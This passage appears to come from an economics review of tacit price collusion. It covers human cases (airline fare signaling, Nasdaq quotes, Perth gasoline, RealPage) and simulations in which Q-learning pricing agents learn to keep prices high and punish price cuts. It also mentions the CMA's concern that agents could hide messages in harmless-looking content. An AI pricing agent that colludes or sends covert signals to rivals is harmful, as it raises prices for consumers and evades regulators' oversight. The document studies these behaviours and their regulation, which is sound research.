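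Hiding names seems to have done more against retaliation. The search found 38 bouts of apparent retaliation in the 2006 auction and 17 in the 2008 auction, which had more than twice as many bids, so the rate per bid fell by about 80%. A bidder that can't see who outbid it can hardly punish the right rival, and some of the 17 bouts are probably coincidences. If all of them were, coincidences at the same rate would account for about eight of the 38 bouts in 2006.

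Bajari and Yeo warn that the licenses, the bidders and the minimum opening bids also changed between these auctions. We therefore can't tell from the final prices how the new rules affected revenue. The 2008 licenses sold for more than twice as much per unit of coverage as the 2006 ones, but they were for lower frequencies, which travel farther and are worth more.

### Fares that nobody could buy

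The airlines' messages were richer, because a published fare has many fields besides its price. In December 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and their jointly owned clearing house, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), which distributed their fares at least once every weekday. A "first ticket date" attached to a fare gave the day sales would start, and a "last ticket date" gave the day they might end. Airlines could also attach footnotes with short labels such as "A" or "32".

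The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) sets out how the airlines allegedly negotiated with these fields. An airline that wanted higher fares filed them with a first ticket date two weeks away and kept selling at the old fares. Its rivals could file the same fares with the same date, propose different ones, or add other routes to the deal. If they had not all agreed as the date approached, the airline postponed it. The increase took effect only when every significant competitor had filed it. Because no customer could buy the proposed fare, the airlines avoided the loss a firm normally takes when it raises its price first.

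Airlines used the same fields to negotiate the removal of discounts. Suppose airline A cut a fare on a route important to airline B. B would file a low fare, set to expire within days, on one of A's most profitable routes. To make the connection clear, B could give this fare its own footnote label, and a code and dollar amount similar to those of A's discount. A would accept the offer by putting the same expiry date on its own discount, and both low fares would then expire.

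The labels also made punishment less risky. When one airline cuts a fare to punish another, a third may mistake the cut for the start of a price war and cut its own fares. Putting the same label on both fares showed every airline which discount the new fare was meant to punish.

There is a strong case for reading these fields as messages, because they had little other use. The airlines changed ticket dates so often that customers couldn't rely on them, and travel agents, who looked up one route at a time, couldn't see the footnote labels. The airlines themselves ran software that sorted each day's changes and picked out the links. The matching replies are evidence that rivals read the messages and acted on them. But this is the government's account, and no court tested it because the airlines settled without admitting anything.

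United and USAir accepted a decree that took effect in November 1993. The other six airlines settled in 1994 on almost identical terms, under a decree lasting ten years (Federal Register, 1994). The airlines could no longer publish first ticket dates, and they could use last ticket dates only in limited circumstances, mainly for promotions that they or a rival had advertised to the public. The decree also banned empty and duplicate footnotes, and fare codes that conveyed anything besides the class and conditions of the ticket. One clause covered fares that were technically on sale but "intended solely to communicate" a plan, such as a higher fare filed next to an identical cheaper one. The airlines remained free to set their own current fares and to respond to each other's.

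Investigators believed the scheme had inflated fares by up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994). If the messages had been essential to the scheme, fares should have stayed lower without them. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Prices fell during the investigation and rose again after the settlement, and Miller concludes that the case had at best a temporary effect on collusion.

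One possible reason is that the airlines found substitutes. The department had worried in 1992 that they might use travel dates as signals. Leff reports in his travel blog post *More on Signaling and Anti-Trust* that American later paid $3 million for doing something close to that. It had published stricter ticket conditions that applied only to future travel, then waited to see whether other airlines matched them. Another possibility is that the airlines no longer needed to negotiate much. They could still see each other's current fares within a day, and after years of bargaining they had a good idea of what their rivals would accept.

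### The missing eighths on Nasdaq

In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange quoted most shares in eighths of a dollar. A dealer offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, including Apple. With only even eighths, the spread could not be smaller than 25 cents.

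Avoiding quotes in odd eighths was a convention that didn't require dealers to send each other messages. Deviations were easy to see, since a single odd-eighth quote would stand out. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, build a model in which dealers can coordinate on wider spreads by avoiding odd eighths.

Others thought the pattern was innocent. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes it to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer even if another dealer quotes a better price, so a dealer gains few customers by narrowing its spread. On this account, each share's economic characteristics explain which fractions dealers use, and the pattern is stable over time.

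The events of late May 1994 are hard to reconcile with that. Several newspapers reported the findings on May 26 and 27. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) documents that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on May 27, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day. Neither the companies nor the way brokers routed orders had changed that much overnight. *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) examines 67 stocks whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. Many of the switches were complete within a day, and spreads changed dramatically with them.

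A sudden collective switch is good evidence of a convention, but it doesn't show how dealers maintained it. The evidence for that came from recorded phone calls, which the Justice Department relied on in part when it sued 24 dealer firms in 1996. In these calls, traders complained to counterparts at other firms who had broken the pattern. The settlement required the firms to record samples of their traders' calls.

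The securities regulator's remedy was more competition. New rules, phased in from January 1997, added dealers' orders on private electronic networks to Nasdaq's public display of the best prices (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). Dealers could post anonymously on those networks, and Simaan and colleagues found that they were more willing to use odd fractions there. In this market, as in the spectrum auctions, competition increased when rivals couldn't tell who had stopped cooperating.

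### Timing and step size in retail gasoline

In Perth, Australia, gas stations have to tell a state agency each afternoon what they will charge the next day, and then keep that price for 24 hours. The agency publishes the prices. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, used 15 years of these data to follow a market as it moved from one pricing pattern to another.

Gasoline prices in Perth rose and fell in cycles, with a sudden jump followed by days of small cuts. A firm that raises its price before its rivals loses customers, so the firms have a common interest in raising prices together, but for years they had no reliable way to coordinate. From about 2010, BP, the market leader, used its own prices to establish a way to do so. Over roughly three years, the major firms converged on raising prices every Thursday and then cutting them by two cents a liter each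 day.

The day and the step size are conventions in the strict sense, since Tuesdays and three cents could have worked equally well. Rivals appear to have responded to BP, because BP experimented first and the others then adopted its timing. BP's early jumps can reasonably count as signals, since BP lost sales by making them and its rivals learned from them what it would do in later weeks. Once the pattern was in place, a Thursday jump gave rivals no new information.

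Retail margins rose during the transition. No regulator broke up the pattern, and it was still in place when the data ended in 2015. A scheme meant to help drivers compare prices also gave every firm a complete daily record of its rivals' prices, so the firms didn't need a private channel.

The Perth market is probably the closest human parallel to the simulated markets where pricing agents compete. The firms set prices at the same time, saw all the prices afterwards, and could communicate only through prices. Some of the largest retailers in the country still took about three years to settle on a day of the week and a number of cents for their price changes.

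### Pricing software in the field

The evidence is more limited when programs set the prices. The best-known study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, examines German gas stations. Software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to these stations in 2017, but there is no public record of which ones bought it.

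Assad and her coauthors therefore inferred adoption from sudden breaks in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time. Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used brand-wide adoption decisions to isolate the software's effect.

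Stations without a nearby competitor earned no more after adopting. Among stations with competitors, margins rose by about 9% on average in the 2020 version of the paper. Where exactly two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted, but rose by about 28% if both did. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted.

If the software merely predicted demand better, stations with no competitor should also have profited from it, but they did not. Some change in how stations compete must therefore be involved, and the delay suggests that it took time to develop. Keppo and colleagues take the finding to mean that coordination may require competitors to use similar algorithms.

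Price records can't show what the programs learned. They may have learned to punish price cuts, or to read a rival's increase as an invitation to follow. The delay would also fit spontaneous coupling. A simpler possibility is that a program follows a fixed rule, without learning, and matches every price cut within minutes, which leaves its rival almost nothing to gain from cutting.

Only a deliberate change to one station's price, like the edited digit in the earlier example, could distinguish these explanations, and ordinary records contain no such changes. An investigator would also need to know which program each station used and when, which the German study had to infer from the speed and pattern of price changes. In the human cases, investigators had more evidence, including data fields that were of no use to customers and recordings of traders' phone calls.

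### RealPage and limits on data

The most prominent US case on pricing software concerns the data available to the software. RealPage sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and that the software used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them. According to Keppo and colleagues, the theory behind the case is that shared information enables coordination.

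RealPage agreed to a settlement, which the department proposed in November 2025, without admitting wrongdoing. The main limits on its data are these:

- The software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it calculates a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.

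RealPage must also stop collecting sensitive data through market surveys, accept a court-appointed monitor, and remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned the rents of competing users.

The theory of repeated games gives some idea of which limits matter. Suppose that two firms could learn of each other's price cuts only through data that arrive 12 periods late. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price would then collect the extra profit for 12 periods before punishment began. With the profits of the standard test market and permanent punishment, cutting doesn't pay if

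$$\delta^{12} \;\ge\; \frac{0.0742}{0.1888} \approx 0.39, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \ge 0.925.$$

Without the delay, the threshold discount factor was 0.39. The delay makes collusion much harder, but a firm that reprices monthly and borrows at 10% a year has a discount factor of about 0.992, so the age limit alone would not stop it from colluding. The geographic limit is probably more effective at preventing landlords from monitoring each other, because one landlord's price cut would not show up in statewide data. The ban on using current private data removes the direct way to monitor rivals.

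These restrictions don't apply to rents that landlords advertise publicly, so a pricing program can still read those rents and receive any signal they contain.

### Where signaling becomes an agreement

Competition law clearly applies when software carries out an agreement between people. *AI and collusion* (2026), a statement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The law is less clear when nobody made an agreement and the programs respond only to each other's public prices.

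US cartel law, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, also requires an agreement. In the airline case, the Justice Department made two arguments that one existed. The first was that the exchanges of proposals and replies were themselves price-fixing agreements. The second was that the airlines had jointly decided to run a system that made coordination unnecessarily easy, even where no particular fare increase could be traced to a deal. The second argument would be hard to apply to two sellers that use unrelated programs on an open market, because they have no such joint system.

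Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official's warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". But RealPage, the department's leading case on pricing software, rests on private data that people chose to share, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat two programs that had worked out a code in their public prices.

The CMA's March 2026 statement addresses such programs more directly. It discusses algorithms that follow a price leader and punish deviations without any human communication. The UK's ban on anticompetitive agreements applies to them only to the extent that their conduct amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of cooperation between firms. However, the CMA can also open a market investigation, through which it may be able to impose remedies for coordination without proving that the firms reached any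 understanding.

The CMA notes that experiments with autonomous agents have produced high prices in simulated markets and that researchers haven't reached a consensus. It also says agents might be able to hide messages in harmless-looking content, though its example is a text about the weather, not a price. It suggests that firms using language models to set prices should test their prompts and consider explicitly instructing the models not to collude.

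The existing rules do not clearly cover a code in the final digit of a price. The airline decree banned fares that served only to communicate, but a customer can buy at 1.77, even if the 7 means something to a rival. The spectrum bids were also genuine offers, and the FCC restricted the bid format for everyone, so it did not have to prove what any bidder meant by the digits. A regulator could similarly limit pricing agents to prices in steps of, say, ten cents. Firms could still send a clear message without coded digits, as T-Mobile did with its bid for Columbia.

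## What Q-learning agents do in simulated markets

In a simulated market, researchers can force one agent to cut its price, see exactly how its rival responds, and repeat the experiment with a thousand newly trained pairs. Ordinary records lack such deliberate price changes. Much of this work follows the design of Calvano and colleagues, who used Q-learning agents in the standard test market.

### How an agent sets and revises its prices

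The agent's table has a row for each of the 225 states, which are the possible pairs of prices from the previous period. Each row has 15 entries, one for each price the agent could charge now. An entry estimates the total profit, discounted to the present, from charging that price now and the price with the highest estimate in every later period.

In each period, the agent either experiments with a random price or charges the price with the highest entry in the current row. The probability of experimenting in period $t$ is $e^{-\beta t}$, where $\beta$ is 0.000004 in the main experiment. This probability starts at 100% and falls to 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

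Once both firms have set their prices, the agent earns a profit $\pi$ and the market moves to a new state $s'$. The agent then updates the entry for the price $p$ it has just charged in the old state $s$:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is a fresh estimate, equal to the profit just earned plus the discount factor $\delta$ times the highest entry in the new row. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old entry moves toward this estimate.

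For example, an agent might have a learning rate of 0.15, a discount factor of 0.95 and an old entry of 5.0. If it earns 0.30 and the highest entry in the new row is 5.6, the new estimate is $0.30 + 0.95 \times 5.6 = 5.62$, and the updated entry is $0.85 \times 5.0 + 0.15 \times 5.62 = 5.093$. At this discount factor, a constant profit earned forever is worth 20 times its per-period amount, so an entry of 5.0 corresponds to earning 0.25 every period. Earning the competitive profit forever would be worth about 4.46, and the monopoly profit 6.75.

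An agent's Q-table can store a punishment that nobody programmed. In the row for both agents having charged 1.78 last period, the highest entry may be the one for 1.78. In the row where the rival charged 1.58 instead, the highest entry may be the one for 1.54. The agent would then stay at 1.78 as long as its rival does, and drop to 1.54 after the rival cuts to 1.58.

Q-learning provably finds the best strategy for a single agent in a stable environment if the agent explores enough. The proof doesn't extend to two agents that learn at the same time, because each keeps changing the other's environment. Researchers therefore have to run the agents and check what they have learned.

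### Where the agents settle

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each parameter setting. They treated a session as finished when neither agent's preferred price in any of the 225 states had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached that point, after about 400,000 to several million periods. The average profit gain, their profit-based version of the collusion index, was between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which experimentation fades.

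In the main experiment it was 85%, but the sessions ended in different ways:

| Final pattern | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Both agents at a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant price | 27.7% | 86.6% | 68.6% |
| Different constant prices | 36.6% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| Cycle of two periods | 23.8% | 84.6% | 29.4% |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 79.3% | 2.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | 84.9% | 50.5% |

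An agent plays a best response if no other strategy would earn it more against its rival's final strategy, starting from the prices the pair has settled on. Agents lost only 0.2% of their potential profit on average, including the sessions in which they did not play a best response.

In about half the sessions, the pair had a convention in the sense used here, because neither agent could gain by changing its behavior alone and other sessions settled at other prices that worked just as well. No single price was focal across sessions, and even 1.78 accounted for only about a fifth of the sessions in which both agents ended at the same constant price. The prices each pair reached depended on its history of experiments.

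The profit gain fell from 85% to 16% as the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, roughly as theory predicts for less patient agents. Part of that 16% may come from the price grid, since agents that settled on the nearest available price above the competitive one would show a gain of about 12%. Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly, contrary to theory. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a lower discount factor also makes the agents overwrite old information faster, which hurts learning. Agents with no memory of past prices also showed only modest gains.

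The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Part of this decline probably reflects poorer learning. The table grows from 3,375 entries to about 50,000 with three firms and over 750,000 with four, while the amount of experimentation stays the same. When three agents experimented more, the gain rose to almost 75%. In early laboratory experiments with people, by contrast, tacit collusion was rare with three sellers and almost absent with four, though later experiments found more of it.

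Unequal costs made less difference than economists usually expect. When one firm's unit cost was 0.25 and the other's was 1, the profit gain was still 71%. Such firms must settle how to share the profit as well as how high to set their prices, and the agents' final prices gave the less efficient firm a disproportionate share of the gain. Random swings in demand lowered the profit gain to between 70% and 80%, depending on the size of the swings. The gain fell most, to below 60%, when a competitor entered and left the market at random, and many price cuts then became profitable.

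### What happens after a forced price cut

High profits alone don't show why neither agent undercuts the other, so Calvano and colleagues ran an impulse-response test. After a pair's strategies had settled, the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for one period, then let both follow their learned strategies.

Suppose both agents have settled at 1.78 and one is forced to cut its price. Whatever the size of the cut, the rival lowers its price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54. The agent that made the cut, now free to choose again, prices just above its rival on average. Both prices then climb back, and in most cases the episode is over after five to seven periods.

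The demand formula shows why the cut is unprofitable. Cutting the price from 1.78 to about 1.60 raises the agent's profit from 0.322 to 0.353 for one period. In the next period, with both prices near 1.54, it earns only about 0.25. The loss in that period is more than twice the earlier gain, and prices are still below their old level afterwards. In over 95% of sessions, the cut that would raise profit most for one period lowered the agent's discounted profit. For cuts from 1.78, the average loss was 3% to 4%.

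Calvano and colleagues interpret this pattern as learned punishment, and they had evidence beyond the price drop itself. After one agent was forced to make a small cut, both agents charged even less than the cut price. A system merely drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first. The agent that made the cut also lowered its own price before it had seen any retaliation, as if its Q-table already reflected the response to come. Across parameter settings, harsher responses were associated with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. Prices came close to the competitive level when agents had no memory or heavily discounted future profits, conditions under which punishment can't work.

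None of the agents learned a grim trigger, a strategy that permanently punishes any deviation. Agents experiment with prices during training, so one would soon deviate by accident and leave both stuck in the punishment. Only strategies that forgive deviations could therefore last through training.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, used a Q-learning agent trained in a simpler market with six prices, from 0 to 5, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers and nobody pays more than 4. The agent charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous period, and 1 otherwise. This strategy is forgiving, because when two such agents meet and one cuts its price, both charge 1 for a single period and then return to 4.

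This punishment is enough to deter a patient seller. At a price of 4, each seller earns 120 per period. Undercutting earns 180 once, followed by 30 in the period of punishment. Cutting doesn't pay if

$$120 + 120\,\delta \;\ge\; 180 + 30\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The strategies in the 15-price market are much less regular. Even among sessions that ended at the same pair of prices, Calvano and colleagues found no common pattern in how the agents responded to other prices, except that they charged much less. In 92% of sessions, the agents also returned to their usual prices from all 225 states. Because they return so consistently, the return to high prices is ambiguous as evidence, and later tests on frozen strategies examine whether the response is really a punishment.

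### Agents that take turns

Real sellers seldom change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, has two Q-learning agents take turns, so that each price stays in force while the rival responds to it. The products are identical and cost nothing to make. At a price $p$ between 0 and 1, customers buy $1-p$ units, all from the cheaper seller. The monopoly price is 0.5, and each seller earns 0.125 per period when both charge it. An agent's state is only its rival's current price, so it can respond to a price cut without a record of past prices.

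Klein first gave the agents seven possible prices, spaced a sixth apart. After 500,000 periods of learning, 667 of 1,000 pairs had settled on a fixed price above the competitive level, and neither agent in these pairs could do better by changing its strategy. Of these pairs, 241 charged the monopoly price of 0.5. When Klein forced one agent in each of the 241 pairs to undercut the other, prices spiraled down and the undercutting agent lost more than it had gained. Both prices later jumped back to 0.5 in a single step. The jumps came at different times in different pairs, so the average path looks like a gradual recovery.

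With 25 prices, the agents almost never settled into such an equilibrium. They undercut each other in small steps until the price was low, then one of them jumped back to a high price and the undercutting began again. This pattern, called an Edgeworth cycle, resembles gasoline prices in Perth. In the classic model, the two firms randomize, each hoping the other will bear the cost of raising its price first. Q-learning agents don't randomize once they stop experimenting, so the same agent always raised its price first and its rival profited.

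Average profits stayed above Klein's competitive benchmark, but these cycles aren't a convention in the sense used here. The agent that profited was playing a best response, but the one that kept resetting the price could have earned more with a different strategy.

Klein attributes the change to the difficulty of learning good responses on a finer grid, where the table has 625 entries instead of 49. The price war may also matter. The coarse grid has only two prices between the monopoly price and zero, so undercutting quickly becomes costly. The fine grid has eleven, and an agent that goes one step below the monopoly price of 0.5 sells to everyone at almost that price. The coarse grid may therefore have made it easier for the agents to coordinate.

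A finer grid was less disruptive in the standard test market. When Calvano and colleagues raised the number of prices from 15 to 100, the profit gain fell to 70%. Customers in that market see the products as different, so a seller can't take the whole market with a tiny price cut. *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, which extends Klein's model, finds that agents can settle on a focal price or a price cycle when uncertainty is limited, but that only price wars remain when it is large.

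### Collusion or a failure to learn

Critics have proposed that high prices come from how the agents learn, without any need for punishment. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested agents that had no memory of past prices or were set to maximize only current profit. Punishment can't support high prices in either case, yet the agents' prices stayed well above cost.

In their explanation, an ordinary Q-learning agent updates its profit estimate only for the price it charged, so it doesn't learn what a lower price would have earned. Asker and his coauthors also tried "synchronous" agents, which calculate what every possible price would have earned and update all the estimates. When these agents maximized only current profit, prices fell to the competitive level. But a synchronous agent needs a model of demand to calculate what an untried price would have earned and, if it also takes future profit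 into account, an assumption about how its rival would have reacted.

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues replied first in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), and more fully in *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023). They call collusion genuine if a reward-punishment scheme keeps prices high, and spurious if the agents have merely missed a chance to earn more. They accept that the high prices Asker and his coauthors found reflected spurious collusion, but attribute them to optimistic initialization, a method of exploration.

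Under this method, every entry in the table starts far too high. Each time the agent tries a price, the entry for that price falls toward its true value and some other price looks better, so the agent works through the prices without choosing at random. But the agent may try a low price only while its rival is charging even less. The entry for that price then drops, and the agent may never try it again, even after the rival has raised its price.

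To compare the two methods, Calvano and colleagues rebuilt the critics' market, in which each unit costs 1, customers pay up to 2, and the cheaper seller gets them all. Agents without memory settled at prices well above cost when they used optimistic initialization, but almost always at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when they explored at random. The researchers then gave the agents one period of memory. Those that explored at random priced competitively when they were impatient and earned more than 80% of monopoly profits when they were patient enough. Those with optimistic initialization charged high prices even when they put almost no value on the future.

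This answers the original objection well because it shows that random exploration removes high prices where punishment is impossible. It also casts doubt on a 2020 robustness check by the same researchers, who started every Q-table entry at a large value, switched off random exploration, and found that the agents colluded almost perfectly. By the later paper's standard, high prices reached this way are weak evidence that the agents learned to punish.

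Random exploration may not be a complete safeguard either. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Lambin in which Q-learning agents with no memory still reach high prices. The spontaneous coupling described earlier can also persist under limited random exploration.

Abada and Lambin make a related objection in a 2023 paper about markets modeled on energy storage. According to Klein, the agents in these markets compete with each other while buying and selling from a limited stock. The agents again reach high prices, but Abada and Lambin attribute this to insufficient exploration rather than sophisticated strategies. Bichler and colleagues report that later work by Abada and others found no collusion in ordinary price competition once Q-learning agents explored enough.

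Calvano and colleagues found that, within the range they tested, profits tended to be highest when agents explored extensively and learned slowly. With more exploration, more sessions also reached a best response. These results suggest that prices were not high because agents had overlooked profitable price cuts, since more experimentation should then have helped them find those cuts and lowered prices.

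The timing of the agents' exploration may explain part of the disagreement. In the main experiment, random choices alone give each entry about 20 visits. The exploration formula implies that half of those visits fall within the first 58,000 periods, when the rival is still choosing about 80% or more of its prices at random. What an agent learns about undercutting in those periods is based on a rival that will soon behave quite differently. An agent can therefore explore a great deal and still have little experience of undercutting a rival that has settled down. Calvano and colleagues' best-response check partly answers this concern because it uses the rival's final strategy, but only half the sessions pass it in full. In a replication, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible strategy against each rival's final one and found that switching to it would raise an agent's profit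 by 17.5% on average.

In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove that agents can get stuck at high prices by chance. Every entry in their agents' Q-tables starts at zero, and the agents explore by the softmax rule, which makes prices with higher entries more likely to be chosen. Suppose every firm happens to charge the same high price in every period of experimentation. The entry for that price becomes positive and all the others stay at zero. When experimentation ends, each firm keeps charging that price because no other has a positive entry. It has never tried a lower price, so it hasn't learned that undercutting would be profitable.

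The probability of this sequence is a lower bound on the chance that prices stay high. The bound is above zero but small. With two firms and 15 prices, the chance that both pick a given price in the first period is 1 in 225. The second period begins in a state the agents haven't seen, so the chance is 1 in 225 again, and they must keep matching until experimentation stops. Other paths can also lead to high prices, so the true probability may be much larger. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so luck in early experiments can determine whether prices end up high or competitive.

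Chica and colleagues class this outcome as spurious, using Calvano and colleagues' term. It is an unlikely explanation for the 2020 results, because those agents made most of their early choices at random, regardless of the entries in the table. Any pair would almost certainly have tried undercutting at some point over hundreds of thousands of periods. The proof still establishes that a stable high price can exist without any threat behind it. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that produce a grim trigger, so the same learning rule can support either outcome.

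*Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning agents learn collusive equilibria too slowly to matter for the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a unit of profit 100 periods away is worth only 0.006 today, yet the agents experiment for hundreds of thousands of periods. At one price change every ten minutes, the average that Bichler and colleagues cite for Amazon in 2018, 850,000 periods would take about 16 years. The paper also objects that both firms are committed to the same algorithm and start using it at the same time.

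Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the timescale is an open issue, but point out that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its agent in a simulation, where a session takes only seconds of computing time. But an agent trained this way has learned to coordinate with its training partner, and would have to coordinate with a different one in the market.

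### Little room for a code

Even if their collusion is genuine, these agents have almost no means of sending messages in the digits of their prices. The 15 prices in the standard market are nearly four cents apart, so an agent cannot change the final digit while keeping its price about the same. To send a message, an agent at 1.78 would have to move at least one full step. By the demand formula, moving up a step reduces its profit for that period by about 4%. Moving down a step raises its profit by a similar amount, so the message would be indistinguishable from an attempt to undercut.

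The rival's response would cost far more. The agents punish nearly any move away from their usual prices, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge Epivent and Lambin's finding that even a price increase can set off a price war. Such a pair has no harmless price variations to use as a code. Giving the agents 100 prices would reduce the gap between adjacent prices to about half a cent, but the agents still couldn't recognize when two prices share a digit.

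The agents also have no private information to communicate. Once learning has ended, an agent's next price depends only on the last two prices, which its rival has also seen. It has no hidden plan to raise its price and no knowledge of demand that its rival lacks. The agents therefore don't face the kind of problem that Revere and the sexton solved with their lanterns.

Whole prices can still serve as a shared memory. In the six-price market of Normann and colleagues, both agents return to a price of 4 after they both charge 1. If the agent that had cut its price charged 2 instead of 1 during the punishment, its rival would stay at 1 for another period. Ordinary competition doesn't explain such a sharp difference. The agents remember only one period, so a matching pair of 1s is their only record that the punishment has taken place. This is the closest these agents come to a signal, though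 a price of 1 gives the rival no information it couldn't have worked out from the previous period's prices.

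## Tests of whether Q-learning agents punish price cuts

In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, nearly all pairs of agents returned to their usual prices from every possible state. The recovery that the researchers interpreted as renewed cooperation after a punishment might therefore have followed any disturbance. To distinguish between these explanations, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the standard test market for two million periods each, switched learning off, and ran a series of tests on the frozen strategies.

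If an agent keeps learning during a test, its response to an unusual price depends on both the rule stored in its table and what it learns as the test runs. Freezing the table leaves only the stored rule and makes the pair of agents simple enough to analyze completely. Each frozen table gives one price for each of the 225 states, so the current pair of prices determines the next pair, and a computer can follow the market from every starting point. But a frozen agent can't adapt to a rival that exploits it, as a learning agent eventually would.

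### The price drop in individual pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the original experiment. They forced one agent to make its most profitable one-period cut, and the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. The average drop was 0.303, from 1.775 to about the competitive price. In 1,006 pairs (98.2%), both agents then returned to their earlier prices or price cycle. This took 4.7 periods on average.

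These counts answer one objection by Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, who pointed out in *Artificial Collusion* that the 2020 results were averages over many sessions, which could hide very different behavior in individual ones. The pattern appears in almost every pair.

Their other objection is harder to meet. They show that a drop and return can come from strategies that leave one firm free to undercut the other. Their example has only two prices, the competitive price (low) and the monopoly price (high). Firm 1 charges the low price only if, in the previous period, it charged the low price and firm 2 the high one. Firm 2 charges the low price only if it charged the high price and firm 1 the low one. Together, the two strategies produce this map:

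| Prices last period (firm 1, firm 2) | Prices next period (firm 1, firm 2) |
|---|---|
| High, high | High, high |
| Low, high | Low, low |
| Low, low | High, high |
| High, low | High, high |

Once both firms charge the high price, they keep charging it. An attractor is a state that leads back to itself, or a cycle of states that repeats forever, and its basin is the set of states that lead to it. The state where both firms charge the high price is this map's only attractor, and its basin contains all four states.

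If an experimenter forces firm 1 to cut its price, the market goes from (low, high) to (low, low) and then back to (high, high). This looks like a price cut, a punishment and a reconciliation, and the cut loses firm 1 money at any discount factor above 0.27. But firm 2 can undercut as often as it likes, because once firm 1 charges the high price, it keeps charging it whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2 could earn 0.368 per period by always charging the low price, 9% more than it earns at the high one. A test that forces a cut only on firm 1 misses this weakness, though the example doesn't show that the pairs in the 15-price market share it.

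### Why a return to high prices proves little

In 914 of their 1,024 pairs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a single attractor whose basin contained all 225 states. These pairs were therefore certain to return to that attractor after a forced price cut or any other disturbance.

They then ran the same test on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random numbers. These pairs had 3.39 attractors on average, and the largest basin covered 77.5% of the states. Even without training, they returned to their earlier prices in 70.4% of trials. The trained pairs returned in 99.2% of trials and took 5.1 periods, compared with 14.1 for the random pairs. Their returns also led to high prices more often, with a collusion index above 0.3 in 94.2% of returns, compared with 68.2% for the random pairs. Training therefore makes the return faster and more reliable, but much of the apparent forgiveness also occurs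 without it.

The map also weakens Calvano and colleagues' argument that a system drifting back to its resting point wouldn't first move further away. In a lookup table, any state can lead to any other, and neighboring prices needn't produce similar replies, so the system can move away before it returns, unlike a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

A single attractor doesn't rule out punishment either. Suppose both firms follow win-stay, lose-shift, which here means charging the high price if both firms charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise. Any mismatch then leads to (low, low), which leads back to (high, high). The map again has one attractor, yet neither firm can gain by departing from the strategy if its discount factor is above 0.27. The grim trigger also punishes cuts but has two attractors, because (low, low) leads back to itself.

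### Price increases that start price wars

A price increase by one firm normally benefits its rival, which gains customers. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that Q-learning agents respond to price increases, as well as cuts, with aggressive price wars. Some agents settled at outcomes worse than competition and punished departures from them.

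Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the price wars by forcing one agent up to the monopoly price for a period. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price from a usual level of 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, well below its best one-round reply to the monopoly price (about 1.66). The pair then returned to its old prices. The response was much the same as after a price cut.

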